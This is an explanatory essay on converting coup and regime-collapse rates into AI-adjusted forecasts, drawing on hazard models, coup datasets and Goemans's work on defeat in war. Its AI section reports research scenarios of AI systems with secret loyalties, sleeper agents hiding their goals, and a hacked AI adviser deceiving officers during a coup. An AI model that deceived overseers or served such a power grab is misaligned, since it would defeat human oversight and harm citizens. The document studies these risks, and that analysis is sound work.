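# How much should AI that replaces soldiers, police and workers change estimates of coup and regime-breakdown risk?

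## Hazards, multipliers and the events they apply to

Coups, revolutions and government collapses are rare in any one country in any one year, but enough have happened since 1945 for political scientists to estimate how often they occur and how much a lost war or a deep recession adds to the risk. Some people forecast the political effects of artificial intelligence by multiplying the historical rate of coups or regime collapses by a factor for AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, police, officials and other workers. Their reasoning is that someone who needs fewer people's cooperation to take or keep power has fewer people who can refuse it. The question here is how large that factor should be. No ruler has ever had a machine army, but many past shocks changed how far rulers depended on other people, and researchers have measured the effects of several.

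Interpreting those measurements requires a little statistics, because researchers report effects in units that look alike but differ a good deal. It also requires checking which event each study counted.

### The hazard and the chance of surviving

A hazard is the rate at which an event happens among those to whom it has not yet happened. For governments, it is convenient to measure hazards per year. If 2 of every 100 governments standing in January fall by December, the hazard is about 0.02 a year. A country whose democracy collapsed last year is no longer at risk of democratic collapse, so keeping it in the denominator would make democracies look safer than they are.

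In continuous time, the hazard h(t) is the probability that the event falls in a very short interval after time t, given that it has not happened by t, divided by the length of the interval. The survival probability S(t) is the chance of reaching time t without the event. The two are tied together by

S(t) = exp(−H(t)),

where H(t) is the hazard added up from the start to time t. When the hazard is a constant h, this becomes S(t) = exp(−ht).

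The exponential compounds the annual risk. A government with a 98% chance of surviving each year has a 0.98¹⁰ = 81.7% chance of surviving ten. If the risk is spread evenly through each year instead of applied once a year, the chance is exp(−0.2) = 81.9%. A hazard of 0.02 a year therefore means about an 18% chance of falling within a decade. This is slightly less than the 20% you get by adding the annual risks, because a government that falls in year three cannot fall again in year seven.

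### Where the multiplier comes from

Many of the studies that measure political survival use the proportional-hazards model, which the statistician David Cox introduced in 1972:

h(t|x) = h₀(t) · exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, x is the factor under study, and β is the number the researcher estimates from the data. For example, x might be 1 for a leader who has just lost a war and 0 for one who has not. The hazard is h₀(t) when x = 0 and h₀(t) · exp(β) when x = 1. The ratio of the second to the first is exp(β), which is the multiplier, or hazard ratio. A β of 0 gives a multiplier of 1, meaning no effect, a β of 1.10 gives about 3, and a β of −0.69 gives about one half.

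The baseline can change over time in any pattern, and the researcher does not need to know that pattern to estimate β. But the formula assumes that the multiplier is the same at every moment and every level of baseline risk, which may or may not hold for real governments. The formula also multiplies effects together, so two factors with multipliers of 2 and 3 have a combined multiplier of 6 unless the researcher adds an interaction term. If x is a quantity instead of a yes or no, a two-unit increase squares the one-unit multiplier, so a modest coefficient can imply an enormous effect when x is well beyond the range in the data.

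Countries also differ in ways that measured variables don't capture. In *Leaders and International Conflict*, Chiozza and Goemans account for this with a "frailty" term, a country-specific number that averages 1 and multiplies the baseline hazard. Leaders of a country with a frailty of 2 lose office at twice the rate that its measured characteristics would predict. A multiplier for war or AI applies on top of that, and its practical effect depends on the hazard it multiplies. Tripling a hazard of 0.001 a year raises the ten-year risk from 1% to 3%, while tripling a hazard of 0.02 raises it from 18% to 45%.

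### Three ratios that are easy to mix up

The first mistake to avoid is applying a hazard multiplier directly to a probability. In the last pair of numbers, the hazard tripled from 0.02 to 0.06 a year, but the ten-year probability rose by a factor of only 2.5, from 1 − exp(−0.2) = 18% to 1 − exp(−0.6) = 45%. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so the higher it already is, the less a given multiplier can raise it. The new survival probability is the baseline survival probability raised to the power of the multiplier. Here that is 0.819³ = 0.549, which leaves a 45% probability of the event.

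Odds ratios are a second source of confusion. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 18% corresponds to odds of 0.22 and 45% to odds of 0.82. The same effect is therefore a hazard ratio of 3, a probability ratio of 2.5 and an odds ratio of 3.7, and a careless reader could report any of them as "times more likely".

How far the three drift apart depends on how common the event is over the period in question. Each row below triples the hazard.

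| Baseline hazard and period | Baseline probability | Probability with hazard tripled | Probability ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 a year, 1 year | 2.0% | 5.8% | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.02 a year, 10 years | 18% | 45% | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 0.02 a year, 30 years | 45% | 83% | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.10 a year, 10 years | 63% | 95% | 1.5 | 11.1 |

The top row applies to a common design in this field, which uses one line of data per country per year and a logistic regression to estimate odds ratios. Because a coup or a collapse is unlikely in any single year, these odds ratios are close to hazard ratios and can be used in their place. This doesn't work for odds ratios that describe outcomes over a decade or by the end of a crisis. For example, an odds ratio of 3 raises a ten-year baseline probability of 18% to 40%, but the same increase requires multiplying the hazard by only about 2.5. Some studies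 instead report the change in percentage points, which can be converted to a multiplier only if the baseline is known.

### What "coup risk" runs together

The phrase covers at least six different events, and a shock that raises one of them may lower another.

The narrowest event is the coup. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive. They count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Gabon provides a clear example. Army officers there overthrew President Ali Bongo on 30 August 2023, less than an hour after the announcement that he had won an election, according to the Kenyan newspaper The Standard. Civilians can also attempt coups. Senegal's prime minister,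 Mamadou Dia, tried in 1962 and failed because he could not win over the army. Powell and Thyne include coups with foreign support, such as the CIA-backed coup in Iran in 1953, but exclude the fall of Idi Amin in 1979 because the Tanzanian army overthrew him.

In a self-coup, a ruler already in office illegally takes more power. Khaled el-Azm lawfully became premier of Syria in 1962, dissolved parliament, ruled by decree and then sought powers beyond the constitution. Powell and Thyne excluded 52 self-coups, so their rate contains none. This matters to anyone who uses the rate, because machines that obey only the ruler might make coups against him rarer and self-coups easier.

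A mass uprising comes from outside the state. In South Korea in 1960, student protests and riots led President Syngman Rhee to resign, and nobody in the government had tried to seize power. Madagascar in October 2025 is harder to classify because the army removed President Andry Rajoelina after weeks of youth protests. A coder could call it a coup or an uprising, depending on whether they give more weight to the army's action or to the protests.

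The remaining events concern regimes, which can outlive their leaders. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz define a regime as the formal and informal rules that determine which interests are represented in the ruling group and whether they can constrain the leader. By this definition, an autocracy broke down in Iran in 1979, although another autocracy replaced it. Tunisia's broke down in 2011, when President Ben Ali fled and the elites who had supported him cooperated in a move toward democracy. Egypt's regime survived the 1981 assassination of President Anwar Sadat, although the assassins had hoped to end the secular regime he led. Hosni Mubarak, another officer from Sadat's inner circle, took over under the same rules. A coup can also leave the regime in place, as when one general ousts another and the junta continues to rule.

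The sixth event is the breakdown of a democracy. Brazil's democracy broke down in a military coup in 1964, so that event counts as both a coup and a breakdown. *Authoritarian Breakdown* (Geddes, 2004) gives it as an example of a coup by officers who had broad public support before they intervened. Other democracies decay without military action, and decay does not always end in breakdown. The V-Dem Institute scores the world's political systems with the help of thousands of country experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025, but that the electoral parts of American democracy have been stable so far.

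These distinctions change results. Geddes and her co-authors find that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. On their figures, researchers who treat every fall of a leader as the fall of a regime underestimate the stability of autocracies by about half, while those who count only democratizations overestimate it by 100%.

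An error in how events are counted can distort the multiplier as well as the baseline. Adam Przeworski and his co-authors concluded in *Democracy and Development* that economic crises do not destabilize dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues object that the data treated consecutive autocracies in the same country as one, so a dictatorship that fell to another dictatorship was not counted as falling. They argue that the finding was therefore only that crises do not bring democratization.

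Older coup datasets similarly mix different kinds of events. When Powell and Thyne merged fourteen earlier lists, they checked 1,259 alleged coups individually and rejected about 800. The rejected cases included 153 of rebel or insurgent fighting, 43 popular protests, and 167 in which nobody had made an overt move for power. Most of these fitted the original compilers' wider definitions. But a multiplier estimated from one of those lists describes a mix of events, and nobody can tell from the number alone which part of the mix it describes.

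### Competing risks

A leader can lose office through an election, a coup or an uprising, and whichever comes first rules out the rest. Statisticians call these competing risks and give each its own hazard. Chiozza and Goemans estimate one model for regular exits and another for forcible removal, so that a lost war can have a different multiplier in each. The hazards add up, and the chance of any one exit depends on all of them. If a leader faces a coup hazard of 0.02 a year and a hazard of 0.08 for ordinary exit, the chance that a coup removes him within ten years is 13%. It would be 18% if a coup were the only way he could leave office. If the hazard of ordinary exit is halved to 0.04, the chance of a coup rises from 13% to 15%, even though the coup hazard is the same. On this arithmetic, a ruler who cancels elections is more likely to be removed by a coup because he stays in office longer.

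The usual method assumes that the separate hazards are independent, so that removing one way of losing office does not change the risk of the others. This is a strong assumption in politics, where people who cannot vote a president out may well turn to the military. Chiozza and Goemans ran two tests of the assumption and were satisfied with it. Neither test rejected independence for leaders as a whole, but the second repeatedly rejected it in the subsamples of democracies and rich countries. They also warn that the second test splits the data at random and can give a different result each time, so these rejections cast some doubt on the assumption but do not refute it.

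### How often these events happen

Published datasets tend to give total numbers of coups, which must be divided by country-years to get a hazard. Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded. The number of independent states more than doubled over those years, but assuming an average of 150 gives about 9,150 country-years. A dissertation, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, uses the updated version of the same data and reports that coups removed 245 leaders between 1950 and 2024, which implies about 18 after 2010. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, counts eleven successful military takeovers in Africa, including palace coups, from 2020 through the Guinea-Bissau coup in November 2025.

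Geddes and her colleagues list 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries of more than a million people, covering 4,587 country-years. That averages about 71 autocracies a year. Some regimes were still in place in 2010, and if their number was close to that average, about 210 had broken down by then.

The annual rate of breakdown is harder to estimate for democracies, because V-Dem's yearly report doesn't give one. The nearest figure comes from the analysis site Re: Russia, which summarizes work by V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg. Of 110 countries that had at least one episode of democratization between 1970 and 2024, 50 had reverted to autocratic rule by 2024. Dividing 50 by the number of years and by seventy democracies in a typical year gives only an order of magnitude, because some of the 50 may never have become full democracies and a country that fell twice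 is counted once.

| Event | Period | Count | Approximate hazard per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup attempt, any country | 1950–2010 | 457 | 5% | Powell and Thyne |
| Successful coup, any country | 1950–2010 | 227 | 2.5% | Powell and Thyne |
| Successful coup, any country | 2011–2024 | about 18 | 0.7% | *Leadership Transitions and Survival* |
| Successful coup, African country | 2020–2025 | 11 | 3.4% | Council on Foreign Relations |
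| Breakdown of an autocracy | 1946–2010 | about 210 | 4.6% | Geddes and colleagues |
| Breakdown of a democracy | 1970–2024 | about 50 | 1.3% | Re: Russia |

The autocracy figure cannot be far off, since the rate would be only 6.1% even if all 280 regimes had collapsed. The coup figures are less certain than they look. In August 2026 Powell and Thyne added a new attempt in Niger to their live data and announced that substantial revisions were coming. A rival count, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois, lists 472 realized coups from 1945 to early 2026, nearly double Powell and Thyne's 245. It also lists 281 conspiracies, which Powell and Thyne exclude, partly because governments often invent plots to justify repression.

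The choice of period affects the baseline even more than the choice of dataset. The long-run average hazard of 2.5% a year gives a 22% chance of a successful coup within a decade, while the recent average of 0.7% gives about 7%. Using the long-run average makes the baseline hazard nearly four times as high, before any adjustment for AI. The recent rate is the better starting point for a forecast of the coming years, but coups cluster. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) describes two successful coups and a failed one within eight weeks.

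Geography matters just as much. Europe had 12 of the 457 coup attempts up to 2010 and Africa had 169, so a worldwide average describes neither region. V-Dem's much larger figures count countries in decline, so they would overstate the rate at which democracies break down. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, ten of them newly so. Ten out of 179 countries is more than 5% in a year, but the decline in these countries has only begun, and some of them were already autocracies.

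Finally, a forecaster has to specify whether an estimate covers one country or the whole world. Eighteen successful coups in fourteen years is about 1.3 a year worldwide. If coups occur independently, the chance of at least one in a given year is 72%, and tripling every country's hazard would raise it to 98%. For a single country at the average rate, tripling the hazard would raise the annual chance from 0.7% to about 2%.

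## What changes when machines replace soldiers, police and workers

The most detailed argument that AI will make power easier to seize is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought, a research institute that studies how advanced AI could change society. *AI-Enabled Coups* considers AI systems well beyond those of 2025. These systems would outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots that do the job of a soldier or a labourer. The report cites researchers and industry leaders who consider this plausible within five or ten years, and acknowledges broad disagreement.

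### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the observation that rulers need people. Even a dictator needs an army to patrol the capital, a civil service to collect taxes and a workforce to keep the power stations running, so the people who do this work always hold some power.

Soldiers can refuse to leave their barracks, officials can resign or leak, and workers can strike. Davidson therefore thinks that dictators have to share power and compromise, because they always face a threat of revolt. He said this in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, according to the transcript, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

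The next claim is that advanced AI could do these people's work. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, each working around the clock. For physical work, Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1.

The last claim is that someone could make the AI loyal to one person. The report doesn't predict this by default, since there will be pressure to build systems that follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can insist that military machines obey him. It is also hard to specify what a machine should do when a president and a court disagree about what the law is, and in a crisis nobody may take the time to try. In one of the report's scenarios, a military under threat from a rival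 buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without anyone having settled which takes priority.

All of this has to be true of the same group at the same time. Robot soldiers are no use to a would-be dictator if they obey the constitution instead of him, or if people still hold most of the weapons.

Forethought also describes two dangers that do not require a ruler to replace his own staff. Developers could give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that the systems appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. A few people could also have exclusive access to superhuman strategy or hacking. A factor for replaced soldiers and workers therefore leaves out much of Forethought's concern.

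### What each group has been able to stop

Of the three groups, soldiers can block a coup most immediately. In the August 2025 AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how military coups work. Soldiers do not want to fight each other and want to be on the winning side, so the plotters have to convince the army that the rest of the army has already joined them. This is why they seize radio stations. Another tactic is to gather the senior commanders, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and wait for someone to object.

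A bluff like this needs few participants. Forethought notes that 60 troops removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. So plotters have rarely lacked people to storm the palace. They need everybody else to do nothing, and attempts fail when they can't secure this. In Moscow in August 1991, hardliners wanted an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but the unit did not attack, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

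Sixty robots would therefore help a plotter very little, because sixty men are easy enough to find. Machines would matter more if they made up so much of an army that nobody had to win over the rest. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed with only 10% of the forces secretly loyal to the plotter, if the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

Police usually face a crowd before the army does. When protesters converged on the Yugoslav parliament in Belgrade in October 2000, many police officers stood aside, and Slobodan Milošević conceded the next day. Police also watch people and collect information, and software can do that work long before robots can make arrests.

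Officials can obstruct a ruler who stays close to the law. In 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Another official carried out the order the same evening, but the refusals turned it into a public scandal. Replacing officials with AI would also give a ruler more capacity. Governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use, and Forethought points out that cheap AI labour would let a leader use them in full against his opponents.

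Workers matter most after power has been seized. In March 1920, right-wing forces took Berlin and proclaimed a new government. Workers went on general strike, many civil servants refused to cooperate, and the putsch was over in four days. Davidson's example is Ghana, where military rulers handed back power because so much of society was unwilling to go along with them. A ruler would have to automate most of an economy to be safe from such refusal, a far larger task than automating a presidential guard.

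### Which hazards rise and which fall

Suppose machines replace many soldiers, police and workers, and obey only the sitting ruler. The table shows the most likely effect on each event.

| Event | Likely change in hazard | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by officers | Falls | Fewer officers have troops to lead against the ruler |
| Uprising that removes the ruler | Falls | Fewer soldiers and police can side with the crowd |
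| Breakdown of an autocracy | Falls | Coups and uprisings both become less likely to end it |
| Self-coup | Rises | The ruler needs fewer accomplices |
| Breakdown of a democracy | Probably rises where self-coups are the main threat | More self-coups may outweigh fewer military coups |
| Seizure by leaders of an AI company | Rises from almost zero | The company's systems could supply the force it lacks today |

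The answers change if the machines obey somebody else. An army of robots under the chief of staff would make a coup by officers easier. Forethought also describes a coup in which most military personnel rely on the same AI adviser. A group of officers hacks it, and it tells everyone at once that the coup already has the army's support. This serves the same purpose as seizing a radio station, but the message would be more convincing. The report adds that job losses and international tension caused by AI could raise the background risk of coups, which would offset some of the reductions in the table.

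Multiplying the general coup rate by a factor for AI may therefore get the direction wrong, because Powell and Thyne's count leaves out self-coups. The 52 self-coups they excluded would give a rate of about 0.6% a year over the same country-years. That is probably too low, since they were not trying to list every self-coup.

There is almost no historical rate of coups by company leaders. In AXRP, Davidson mentions the "banana republic" coups that rich American firms arranged in poor countries, but he knows of no case in which an arms manufacturer used its own weapons to take over a state. He offers two explanations: the manufacturer would need soldiers, whom the military trains and who are committed to the rule of law, and several rival suppliers would have to conspire. A company that made autonomous weapons would not need the soldiers, and if its AI designed most of a country's weapons,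 it would not need the rivals either. This mechanism is plausible, but forecasters can't estimate the risk by multiplying a historical rate of zero. A forecaster who takes the risk seriously has to estimate it directly and add it to the others as a competing risk.

Some outcomes would not appear as events in any of these datasets. Davidson considers China and Russia at very large risk of what he calls an executive coup because their leaders start from such a strong position. But if a leader there used AI to make himself impossible to remove, researchers would record another year of regime survival. Hadshar described a democratic version to the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in which voters still choose between candidates but a handful of very rich people settle foreign policy, investment and what the public hears. Nobody would have seized office, so researchers would have no coup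 to record.

### How far replacement has gone

By late 2026, no country had come close to replacing its army or police with machines, and none had fielded robots that could hold a capital city without human troops. Davidson said in 2025 that drones were already making a big difference in some military situations, but that robots able to match "human boots on the ground" were a much more advanced technology. Forethought wrote the same year that military AI was designed only to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for keeping it within the law. It judged these systems too limited and too few for a hacker to stage a coup with them.

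Cameras and face-recognition software do part of the police surveillance in many cities. Officers still make the arrests and confront the crowds, so a ruler who wants to clear a square has to ask people to do it.

The multiplier for replaced soldiers is therefore close to 1 today, though it could change. Other effects could come sooner. An elected leader doesn't need a robot army to wear down the checks on his power, and Davidson thinks today's systems could already do much of the monitoring and censorship that help him do it.

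### Objections to the argument

One objection is that machines still depend on people to build and repair them, supply their chips and decide what they do. Davidson raises a version of this objection to the idea of a coup by an AI company. He says on AXRP that an automated military would have hundreds of AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment. Secretly putting them all under one group's control might be too hard, particularly with contractors checking the designs and a military already on guard against Chinese spies.

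Forethought replies that AI will eventually do the designing and manufacturing too. Until then, the ruler depends on fewer people, and it isn't obvious how much safer that makes him. He can vet and overpay five hundred technicians more easily than fifty thousand soldiers, but the whole army may stop if the technicians walk out. A country that buys its machines abroad also depends on the seller, who can withhold updates or, as Davidson suggests, sell only systems with safeguards against this kind of use.

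The change will also be gradual. While most soldiers are still human, they can fight back, and Davidson admits that he has to explain why, in a coup with limited machines, "the existing military doesn't just seize back control". He answers that the plotters would need another source of legitimacy, such as a president who supports them and presses the army to stay out. Such a coup would resemble the many past coups that had political backing. The 10% scenario is his best reply, but it depends on how the remaining 90% behave. Soldiers may do nothing if they mistakenly believe that their colleagues support the coup, but they have much less reason to hold back if they can see that a small robot force is acting alone.

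An officer who expects machines to make him irrelevant also has a reason to stage a coup while he still commands troops. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, built up a separate guard regiment that was better equipped than the regular army, and the officers who overthrew him in 1966 listed this among their grievances. A programme to build a loyal robot army could provoke the same response, so the risk of a coup could rise for some years before it falls.

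However, the officers affected by automation may not see it as a threat. Forethought expects competition between countries to drive automation, with generals asking for machines because their rivals have them. Each purchase would be easy to justify, and anyone who warned about coups could be dismissed as speculating. This seems plausible for drones that save soldiers' lives, but less so for a force that answers only to the president's office, because officers have recognised that kind of threat before.

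### Whether the machines would obey

The argument depends on developers being able to make an AI system loyal and to know that they have succeeded. Forethought acknowledges that they may fail, and that a system could appear to obey while pursuing a goal nobody intended. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their goals until they can act on them. In 2025, Forethought judged such deception basic and easy to discover, but warned that hidden loyalties in more advanced systems could be very hard to detect.

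A defence ministry would therefore have reason to doubt its robots. But a robot with a hidden goal would not necessarily protect citizens from a dictator. It might obey an order to fire on a crowd because refusing would expose it, and such refusals have stopped rulers in the past.

Davidson responds to doubts about the machines' obedience by arguing that a ruler's beliefs matter more than the facts. A president who knows that his robots are unreliable would be unwise to arm them. One who wrongly believes that they will obey him may go ahead, and the coup may end the country's democracy before he discovers his mistake and loses control. Unreliable machines therefore reduce the risk of a self-coup only if rulers know that they are unreliable.

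Engineers could also deliberately build in refusal. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law, buying military AI from several suppliers and ensuring that no one person can command enough of it to stage a coup. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people in authority may be able to remove such safeguards once those safeguards become inconvenient. Forethought accepts that this could happen, but argues that a government cannot change a supplier's contract by itself. It also expects many leaders to be opportunists who would seize power only if it were easy.

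If the safeguards held, replacing soldiers, police and workers with AI could lower the risk of a coup or self-coup. Davidson thinks a country whose AI systems were firmly committed to the balance of power could be much more stable than any democracy today. For such a country, the multiplier on that risk would be well below 1.

### The probabilities people have stated

Davidson has publicly given a numerical estimate of the risk at least twice. The first was in the July interview quoted above, Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025). Asked about the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years, he said, "I would guess it's 10% or something," referring to the United States. He put the risk from existing political trends, ignoring AI, at around 2%. Asked about the next five years, he said there was a risk but gave no figure.

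A 10% chance over 30 years leaves a 90% chance of survival, so the annual hazard is −ln(0.9)/30, or about 0.0035. The implied multiplier depends heavily on the baseline.

| Baseline hazard per year | Chance over 30 years without AI | Multiplier needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.013 (the rough average for democracies since 1970) | 32% | 0.27 |
| 0.00067 (Davidson's own 2%) | 2% | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 1.5% | 7 |
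| 0.00005 | 0.15% | 70 |

Dividing Davidson's 10% by his 2% gives a multiplier of about 5. If his 10% covers only coups that use AI, and the 2% should be added to it, the multiplier is closer to 6. Someone who accepted his 10% but thought American democracy safer than he does would need a multiplier of 7 or even 70. The first row uses an unsuitable baseline, the average democracy, against which his 10% would mean that AI made the United States safer.

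The historical record is too short to distinguish between the two lowest baselines. Suppose that twenty established democracies had each gone 75 years without a successful coup, which makes 1,500 country-years. The chance of a record that clean would be 47% with an annual hazard of 0.0005 and 93% with 0.00005, so it would not be surprising under either baseline. Yet the choice of baseline alone makes the multipliers differ by a factor of ten, so someone who gives a multiplier of 70 does not necessarily expect AI to have a larger effect than someone who gives 7.

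Davidson gave 10% again on the AXRP podcast, this time without a time limit, and called the number "very made up". He considered it fairly likely that a few companies would control superintelligent AI and that their leaders would want more power. He was less sure that an executive would do something as extreme as building in a secret loyalty, or that it would work. He suggested two uncertain steps at about 40% each, which multiply to 16%. He wondered whether the total should be higher, since a head of state and a company offer separate routes. Two independent routes at 16% each would give a combined 29%. His reasoning fits anything from 10% to 30%, and his repeating 10% is not evidence that the figure is precise.

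A constant multiplier also doesn't fit his view of the timing. He told the Future of Life Institute that the danger would probably emerge and be settled within about four years. If the hazard stays at his baseline of 0.00067 a year for the other 26 years, it has to be about 0.022 a year during those four, or 33 times the baseline, for the overall risk to reach 10%. He thinks the risk could fall below today's level after that four-year period.

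These numbers do not apply to other countries or events. A multiplier of 70 raises a baseline risk of 0.005% a year to 0.35%, which is still small. The same multiplier applied to the recent worldwide rate of successful coups, 0.7% a year, would give the average country a 39% chance of a successful coup every year.

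## Defeat in war

Historians have documented the past century's wars, and what happened to the leaders who lost them, well enough for researchers to measure how defeat affects a ruler's chances of staying in power. Defeat is also relevant here because the soldiers who kept a ruler in power may no longer be willing to do so after losing a war. Estimates of the effect range from no clear increase in risk to an eightfold increase, depending mainly on which event the researcher counts and how much time has passed since the defeat.

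### How much defeat raises the risk

Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, studied 2,130 leaders from 164 countries who held office between 1919 and 2003. He estimated one model for regular exits, such as retirements, term limits and lost elections, and another for what he calls irregular removals, in which someone breaks the country's rules to remove the leader. Nearly all irregular removals involve force or the threat of it, so they closely match forcible removals. For comparison, he estimated a third model covering every loss of office. All three models control for economic growth, regime type and whether the leader took power irregularly. The table compares leaders in the first year after a defeat with leaders at peace.

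| Event counted | Coefficient on defeat in war | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss of office | 0.680 | 0.255 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.3 |
| Regular exit | −0.534 | 0.507 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.6 |
| Forcible removal | 2.096 | 0.340 | 8.1 | 4.2 to 16 |

The same defeats double the hazard of losing office and multiply the hazard of forcible removal by eight. Both can be true because forcible removals made up only 477 of the 1,973 exits in Goemans's data. He expected defeat to have little effect on regular exits, since people who want to overthrow a beaten leader have reason to act before the next election or party congress removes the leader. The estimate of 0.6 for regular exits fits this expectation, although its interval is wide enough to include a moderate increase.

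Within a year of an irregular removal, 41% of leaders had gone into exile, 22% had gone to prison and 18% had lost their lives. Only 8% of leaders who left by the rules suffered any of these fates. Defeat therefore raises the risk of the exits that leaders have most reason to fear, and a researcher who looked only at the total number of exits would miss most of the increase.

### How long the danger lasts

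The eightfold increase applies only to the first year, because Goemans assumed the danger fades. He coded a defeat as 1 in the first year, one half in the second, one third in the third, and so on. With his coefficient of 2.096 for forcible removal, the multiplier drops from 8.1 in the first year to 2.9 in the second, 2.0 in the third and 1.5 in the fifth. He chose this pattern instead of estimating it from the data, so the true effect could fade faster or more slowly.

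A multiplier of 8 is therefore too high for a ten-year forecast. Goemans's multipliers average about 2.3 over the decade after a defeat. The effect fades with time since the defeat, not with the leader's time in office. Chiozza and Goemans tested whether time in office changes the effect on forcible removal and found no sign that it does.

### Why officers act after a defeat

Goemans attributes the rise in forcible removals to the threat that defeat poses to officers who could carry out a coup. Armies that lose wars are often reorganised, which can end the careers of commanders who performed badly. The victor may also demand limits on the defeated army's size and weapons. Officers who seize power can block these reforms and perhaps the peace treaty.

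Defeat also makes a coup more likely to succeed. Soldiers find it easier to believe that others will join the plot, because everyone has seen the leader fail and knows that others have too. Goemans's examples are Daniel Salamanca and José Luis Tejada Sorzano, two Bolivian presidents who fell over the Chaco War with Paraguay in the 1930s, and King Constantine I of Greece, who lost his throne after a disastrous war with Turkey.

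### Foreign armies and chosen wars

Part of the multiplier comes from removals by foreign armies rather than by a ruler's own soldiers. An occupying army usually removes the government it has beaten, and this counts as an irregular removal, as a coup does. Foreign forces carried out 43 of the 478 irregular removals between 1919 and 2003. The share is probably much higher among leaders who had lost a war. If foreigners carried out half of the removals that followed defeats, for instance, the multiplier for removal by a leader's own countrymen would be between 4 and 5 instead of 8.

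Goemans's multiplier of 8.1 covers both coups and foreign conquest. He did not estimate a separate multiplier for domestic removals. The competing-risks method requires the risks to be independent, and when he split irregular removals into domestic and foreign ones, one of his two statistical tests indicated that they no longer were.

The same data offer a partial check from international crises that end in defeat without a full-scale war, as when a government backs down under threat. Defeat in such a crisis multiplied the hazard of forcible removal by about 2.4, with an interval from 1.3 to 4.5. Because these crises seldom bring an occupying army, the result suggests that defeat endangers rulers even without foreign occupation. Losing a crisis is also less humiliating than losing a war, so 2.4 is probably too low for the domestic part of the war effect.

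Rulers also choose many of their wars, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. By 1978 Uganda's economy was collapsing and President Idi Amin was losing control of his army. He began purging his inner circle, including his vice-president, General Mustafa Adrisi. After Adrisi was hurt in a suspicious car accident, soldiers in two elite regiments who were loyal to him revolted. Amin crushed the revolt, the survivors fled to Tanzania, and he sent troops across the border after them. Tanzania fought back and overthrew him the following year. A researcher would record that Amin was forcibly removed after a defeat, but he was in danger before the war began, and that danger was one reason he started it.

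If many losing leaders resembled Amin, the multiplier would exaggerate the effect of defeat, because some of them would have fallen anyway. It could also understate the effect, because leaders who expect a coup if they lose may avoid any war they could lose, so those who were defeated would be the ones with less to fear. Goemans doubts that this caution explains much, since it would predict a weak link between defeat and forcible removal and he finds a strong one. But the link could be strong even if many leaders were cautious. Goemans did not estimate a model of how leaders choose their wars, which he notes would need at least three equations.

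Goemans's regression separates leaders who started a conflict from those who were attacked. Starting one is associated with 0.35 times the hazard of forcible removal. Goemans suggests that potential plotters are busy at the front, where some leaders have sent them for that reason. Or perhaps only secure leaders risk starting wars. Because effects multiply in this model, a leader who starts a war and loses it has 8.1 × 0.35 = 2.8 times the hazard of a leader at peace. For a leader who is attacked and loses, the figure is about 10, although the separate effect of being attacked is not statistically significant.

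The resulting risks are large even with the lower figure. The table uses Goemans's estimates for leaders who took power irregularly to compare those who stay at peace with those who start a war in their first year and lose it. Each entry is the chance that a leader in office at the start of the period is forcibly removed during it, leaving aside other ways of losing office. Mixed regimes combine democratic and autocratic institutions.

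| Leader | First year | Second and third years | Fourth and fifth years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocrat, at peace | 9% | 7% | 7% |
| Autocrat, defeated | 24% | 17% | 11% |
| Leader of a mixed regime, at peace | 15% | 12% | 11% |
| Leader of a mixed regime, defeated | 37% | 27% | 17% |
| Leader of a parliamentary democracy, at peace | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Leader of a parliamentary democracy, defeated | 9% | 7% | 4% |

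Defeat multiplies the chance by between 2.5 and 3 in the first year, and by about 1.6 in the fourth and fifth years. The multiplier falls because Goemans assumed that the effect of defeat fades. The baseline matters as much as the war, because in the first year a defeated parliamentary leader runs about the same risk as an autocrat at peace.

### Whether democratic leaders pay a higher price

Voters can remove a leader who loses a war, so defeat would seem to hurt democratic leaders most. Supporters of this view often cite *War and the Survival of Political Leaders*, in which Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson (1995) studied how long leaders stayed in office after the start of wars between 1816 and 1975. They concluded that going to war puts a leader's hold on office at risk, and that long experience in power protects authoritarian leaders from this risk more than it protects democratic ones.

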